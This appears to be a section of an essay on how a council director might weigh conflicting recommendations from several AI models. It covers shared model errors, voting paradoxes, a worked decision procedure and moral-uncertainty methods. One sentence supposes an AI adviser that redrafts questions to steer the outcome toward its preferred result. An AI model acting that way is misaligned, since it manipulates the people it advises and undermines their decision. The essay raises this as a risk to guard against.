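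*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting helps language models answer correctly. Five open models were given yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, and 25 answers were pooled from each model. None of five ways of combining the 125 answers consistently beat a single answer. Weighting answers by the models' stated confidence didn't help, because that confidence was a poor predictor of whether an answer was right. On questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as guessing.

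The question sets were small (35 expert questions and 100 of every other kind), so the researchers could have missed modest gains. One model's accuracy on factual questions did rise from 74% to 80% when they took a majority vote of its own answers. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, so voting was unlikely to help there.

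Their evidence of shared errors is more direct. When several models got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models random strings of characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. Some pairs still agreed more often than chance would predict, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The strings had no right answer, so shared knowledge can't explain the agreement.

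*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a test with right answers. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, though a user may not know in advance which model is best. A majority can do worse than its best member simply because the other members are weak. But the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which suggests shared mistakes.

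For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often.

Buying models from different vendors may not make their advice more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The paper suggests using a small set of trusted answers to choose a voting method. A council could similarly use last year's forecasts, whose outcomes it knows, to choose how to combine its models' advice.

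The case for consulting several models is stronger when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between independently trained models can be a good way to select answers to reasoning problems, but that this depends on their errors being independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes advisers whose estimates are spread out from advisers whose errors are only weakly correlated. For example, two models might always give different travel times, yet both underestimate them whenever it snows.

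For numerical estimates, a formula shows how much an average gains. If each estimate has a typical error *s*, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of

*s* · √[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*].

Suppose the models' estimates of the town's benefit under Plan A are typically off by 6 points. If their errors were independent, averaging 15 estimates would reduce the typical error to about 1.5 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging three estimates would reduce it to 4.9 points and averaging 15 to 4.4, and adding more models could never bring it below 4.2. The director would do better to time some journeys than to consult a sixteenth model.

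Some products already compare models for the user. Engelland's *Why consensus is not verification* describes Perplexity's Model Council, which sends a question to three leading models and has a fourth combine their answers. Users are supposed to slow down when the models disagree, which is sensible. But Engelland calls agreement between AI advisers "your green light", despite warning that models share blind spots.

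### Why a vote doesn't settle values

In the council's case, Plan A is best for an adviser with an inequality aversion below 0.54, Plan B between 0.54 and 2, and Plan C above 2. Suppose the director's three advisers have values of 0.3, 1 and 4. Each plan gets one first-choice vote, so she compares the plans in pairs. Plan B wins, beating each of the other plans by two votes to one. The advisers at 1 and 4 prefer it to Plan A, and those at 0.3 and 1 prefer it to Plan C.

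If she replaces the adviser whose value is 1 with one whose value is 0.3, Plan A wins, and if the replacement's value is 4, Plan C wins. With advisers like these, the winner is always the plan favoured by the adviser with the middle value, so whoever chooses the panel in effect chooses the weights. The procurement team could do this without realising it if it picked three models for their price.

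A majority of councillors has a mandate to choose between the plans, but a majority of models does not. There is also no obvious way to count models, since a vendor with three models on the list would get three votes, and so would one model with three sets of instructions. Engelland describes two advisers, Adrian and Elara, that run on the same underlying model but use different analytical frameworks. They can help an executive notice something she had missed, but their votes would reflect only their designer's choice of frameworks.

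Voting can also produce a result that contradicts itself. Suppose the director's three advisers all accept that the rural district should come first if its clients are worse off and the worse off should have priority, and not otherwise. They answer as follows:

| | Are rural clients worse off? | Should the worse off have priority? | Should the rural district come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
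| Adviser 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for putting the rural district first and rejects the conclusion. This is called the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining judgments can guarantee a consistent result if it accepts every consistent set of individual answers, counts everyone equally and treats every question the same way.

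The director would put the rural district first if she counted votes on the reasons, but not if she counted votes on the conclusion. An adviser that knew which count she would use could try to influence the result by redrafting the questions. She can avoid the dilemma because neither question needs a vote among AI models. Her staff can investigate whether rural clients are worse off, which is largely a factual matter, and whether the worse off should have priority is for councillors to decide.

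### A procedure for the council's case

The director could apply these points in order. This procedure combines research and arguments on conflicting advice but has not been tested, and the results below are invented to illustrate it.

Before she reads any of the models' answers, the director writes down her provisional choice and her reasons, so that she can't later construct reasons to fit the advice. She also writes down what would change her mind, because she may cling to her first view.

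She then has an analyst ask each model the same question 20 times, each time in a new conversation. The first model recommends Plan A 18 times, and the second recommends Plan B 17 times. The third, which had originally recommended Plan C, recommends Plan B 12 times and Plan C eight times. The original three-way conflict was therefore partly due to chance.

Next the analyst separates forecasts from weights. He asks each model to estimate how well clients in each district would live under each plan, without recommending one. The first and third models give the town 60 points under Plan A, as in the council's description, but the second predicts that traffic will reduce this to 54. He then gives all three the same figures, with the town at 60, and asks again for a recommendation. The second model switches to Plan A, so its recommendation had differed from the first model's only because of its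 traffic forecast. The third still divides its answers between Plans B and C, as an adviser with an inequality aversion of about 2 might, so its disagreement is about values.

Staff check the disputed forecast against evidence. Two models had given 60 for the town's benefit under Plan A, but only because both had copied the figure from the description. After carers record their journeys for two weeks, the assessor revises the benefit to 57.

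The director takes the weights from the council's mandate, starting with the law and then the policies that councillors have approved. Suppose councillors have approved an adult social care strategy to narrow the gap between town and countryside. That rules out judging plans by total benefit alone, but it doesn't set a number. The director can't adopt the third model's apparent value of 2 instead, because nobody with a mandate chose it.

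She therefore works out the range of inequality aversion over which each plan wins, and how far it depends on the disputed forecast.

| Town's benefit under Plan A | Plan A wins | Plan B wins | Plan C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (council's description) | Below 0.54 | 0.54 to 2 | Above 2 |
| 57 (after timing journeys) | Below about 0.25 | About 0.25 to 2 | Above 2 |
| 54 (second model's forecast) | Never | Below 2 | Above 2 |

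She shouldn't favour a plan just because it wins over a wide range of values. Plan C wins at every value above 2, but that doesn't make councillors likely to hold such a value.

Councillors can settle the matter without knowing what inequality aversion is. On the revised figures, moving from Plan A to Plan B takes 12 points from the town and gives 10 to the rural district. Moving from B to C takes 9 and gives 6. The director can describe each exchange in terms of visits, baths and meals, and ask whether it is worth making. She decides that the strategy of narrowing the gap supports the first exchange, which loses little, so she drops Plan A. The strategy doesn't show whether councillors would accept the second exchange, in which a third of the points taken from the town are lost.

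Because the mandate doesn't cover that question, she refers it to councillors and gives them the best case for each answer. If carers' contracts require her to act before the councillors meet, she can run Plan B for three months. Anyone who accepts the first exchange prefers Plan B to Plan A, and she can still move to Plan C later.

Finally, she records the dissent. She lists the models, versions and dates, the exact questions, and the count of all 60 recommendations, including those she rejected. She also writes down the best argument for Plan A and what would have led her to choose it, such as councillors deciding that total hours matter most. A client who loses an evening visit can then challenge a particular figure or priority, and someone will be able to answer the challenge.

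### Weighing moral views against each other

Councillors may be unsure how much priority the worst off should get. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and have proposed methods for deciding under it, which would produce an answer even when the mandate doesn't specify one.

One method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for cases where a person can compare what is at stake on different moral views. She assigns each view a probability, scores each option by how good it would be if that view were right, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. A view that is probably wrong can still affect her choice if the stakes would be high were it right, just as it can be sensible to insure against an unlikely but serious loss.

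Suppose a councillor thinks it 70% likely that plans should be judged by total benefit and 30% likely that they should be judged by the benefit to the worse-off district. Judging by total benefit and judging by average benefit come to the same thing here, because the number of clients is fixed. The choice shouldn't matter, but it does:

| How the councillor scores the first view | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
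|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit (38.5, 37.5, 36) | 32.95 | 35.25 | **36.00** |
| Total benefit (77, 75, 72) | 59.90 | **61.50** | 61.20 |
| Both views rescaled so that best is 1 and worst is 0 | **0.70** | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Each entry is 0.7 times the plan's score on the first view plus 0.3 times its score on the second. The probabilities and the facts are the same in every row, but a different plan scores highest in each. The councillor has to decide how many points of total benefit matter as much as one point for the worse-off district, and neither moral view provides a way to convert between the two. Rescaling the views to an equal range assumes that equally much is at stake on each. Another objection to weighting views by probability is that a very improbable view can dominate the result if it assigns large enough stakes to the decision.

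The moral parliament avoids adding up such scores. Nick Bostrom described the idea in 2009, crediting joint work with Ord. Each moral view is given imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Under simple majority voting, the 70 delegates for total benefit would always beat the 30 for the worse off, so Bostrom proposed that delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote.

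In the council's case, the delegates would then expect a 70% chance of Plan A and a 30% chance of Plan C if they didn't compromise. The larger group judges plans by their average benefit, which would be 37.75 in expectation, slightly more than Plan B's 37.5. The smaller group judges them by their lowest benefit, which would be 24.8 in expectation, much less than Plan B's 30. A small concession on some other decision should therefore be enough to win the larger group's support for Plan B.

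That compromise is attractive, but somebody has to invent its rules. The result could change if the delegates had different subjects to trade or a different voting rule, and nobody can observe what imaginary delegates would agree to. Using AI models as the delegates wouldn't remove the problem, because somebody would still have to write their instructions. A client who lost a visit this way could also fairly object that the bargain never took place.

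Both methods were designed for a person who is unsure what is right, and they require her to assign probabilities to moral views. The director's probabilities have no more public authority than a vendor's training of its AI system. A councillor might use either method to test her own thinking before a vote, but the council already consists of real delegates, who can explain their compromises and be voted out over them.

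### Cost, delay and paper exercises

An analyst can automate the 60 queries and have the answers the same day. Timing journeys takes two weeks, and the next committee meeting may be a month away. If a plan is to run for a year, a four-week delay loses about 8% of the improvement it would bring over the current arrangements. If the checks have a 20% chance of preventing a mistake that would waste half of that improvement, they save 10% of it on average, so the delay is just worth it. If the chance is only 10%, they save 5%, and the director should act sooner.

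The council can't do all this for forty decisions a week. It would make more sense for it to settle the trade-off between town and countryside once, as a policy, and let staff apply it to individual cases. The director can also stop early if one plan is best under every plausible forecast and every weighting the mandate allows, however much the models disagree.

Checking only the decisions where the models disagree would save time but miss mistakes the models share. A council that works this way should also examine a random sample of the other decisions and compare the forecasts with what later happened.

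The greater risk is that people follow the procedure only on paper. A busy director could choose a plan first and fill in the file afterwards, and an AI model could write convincing reasons for her in seconds. An auditor could look at whether she recorded her first choice before the models' answers, whether any check changed a figure, and whether she ever changed her mind. If thirty files contain no changes, either her first choices were unusually good or the procedure was not being followed. Setting a target for changes would not help, because staff could meet it by recording first choices they never held.

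A council could test whether the procedure is worth the effort by using it for a random half of similar decisions. It could then compare the two halves on forecast accuracy, staff time, and how often an outsider could tell from the file why the council made its decision.
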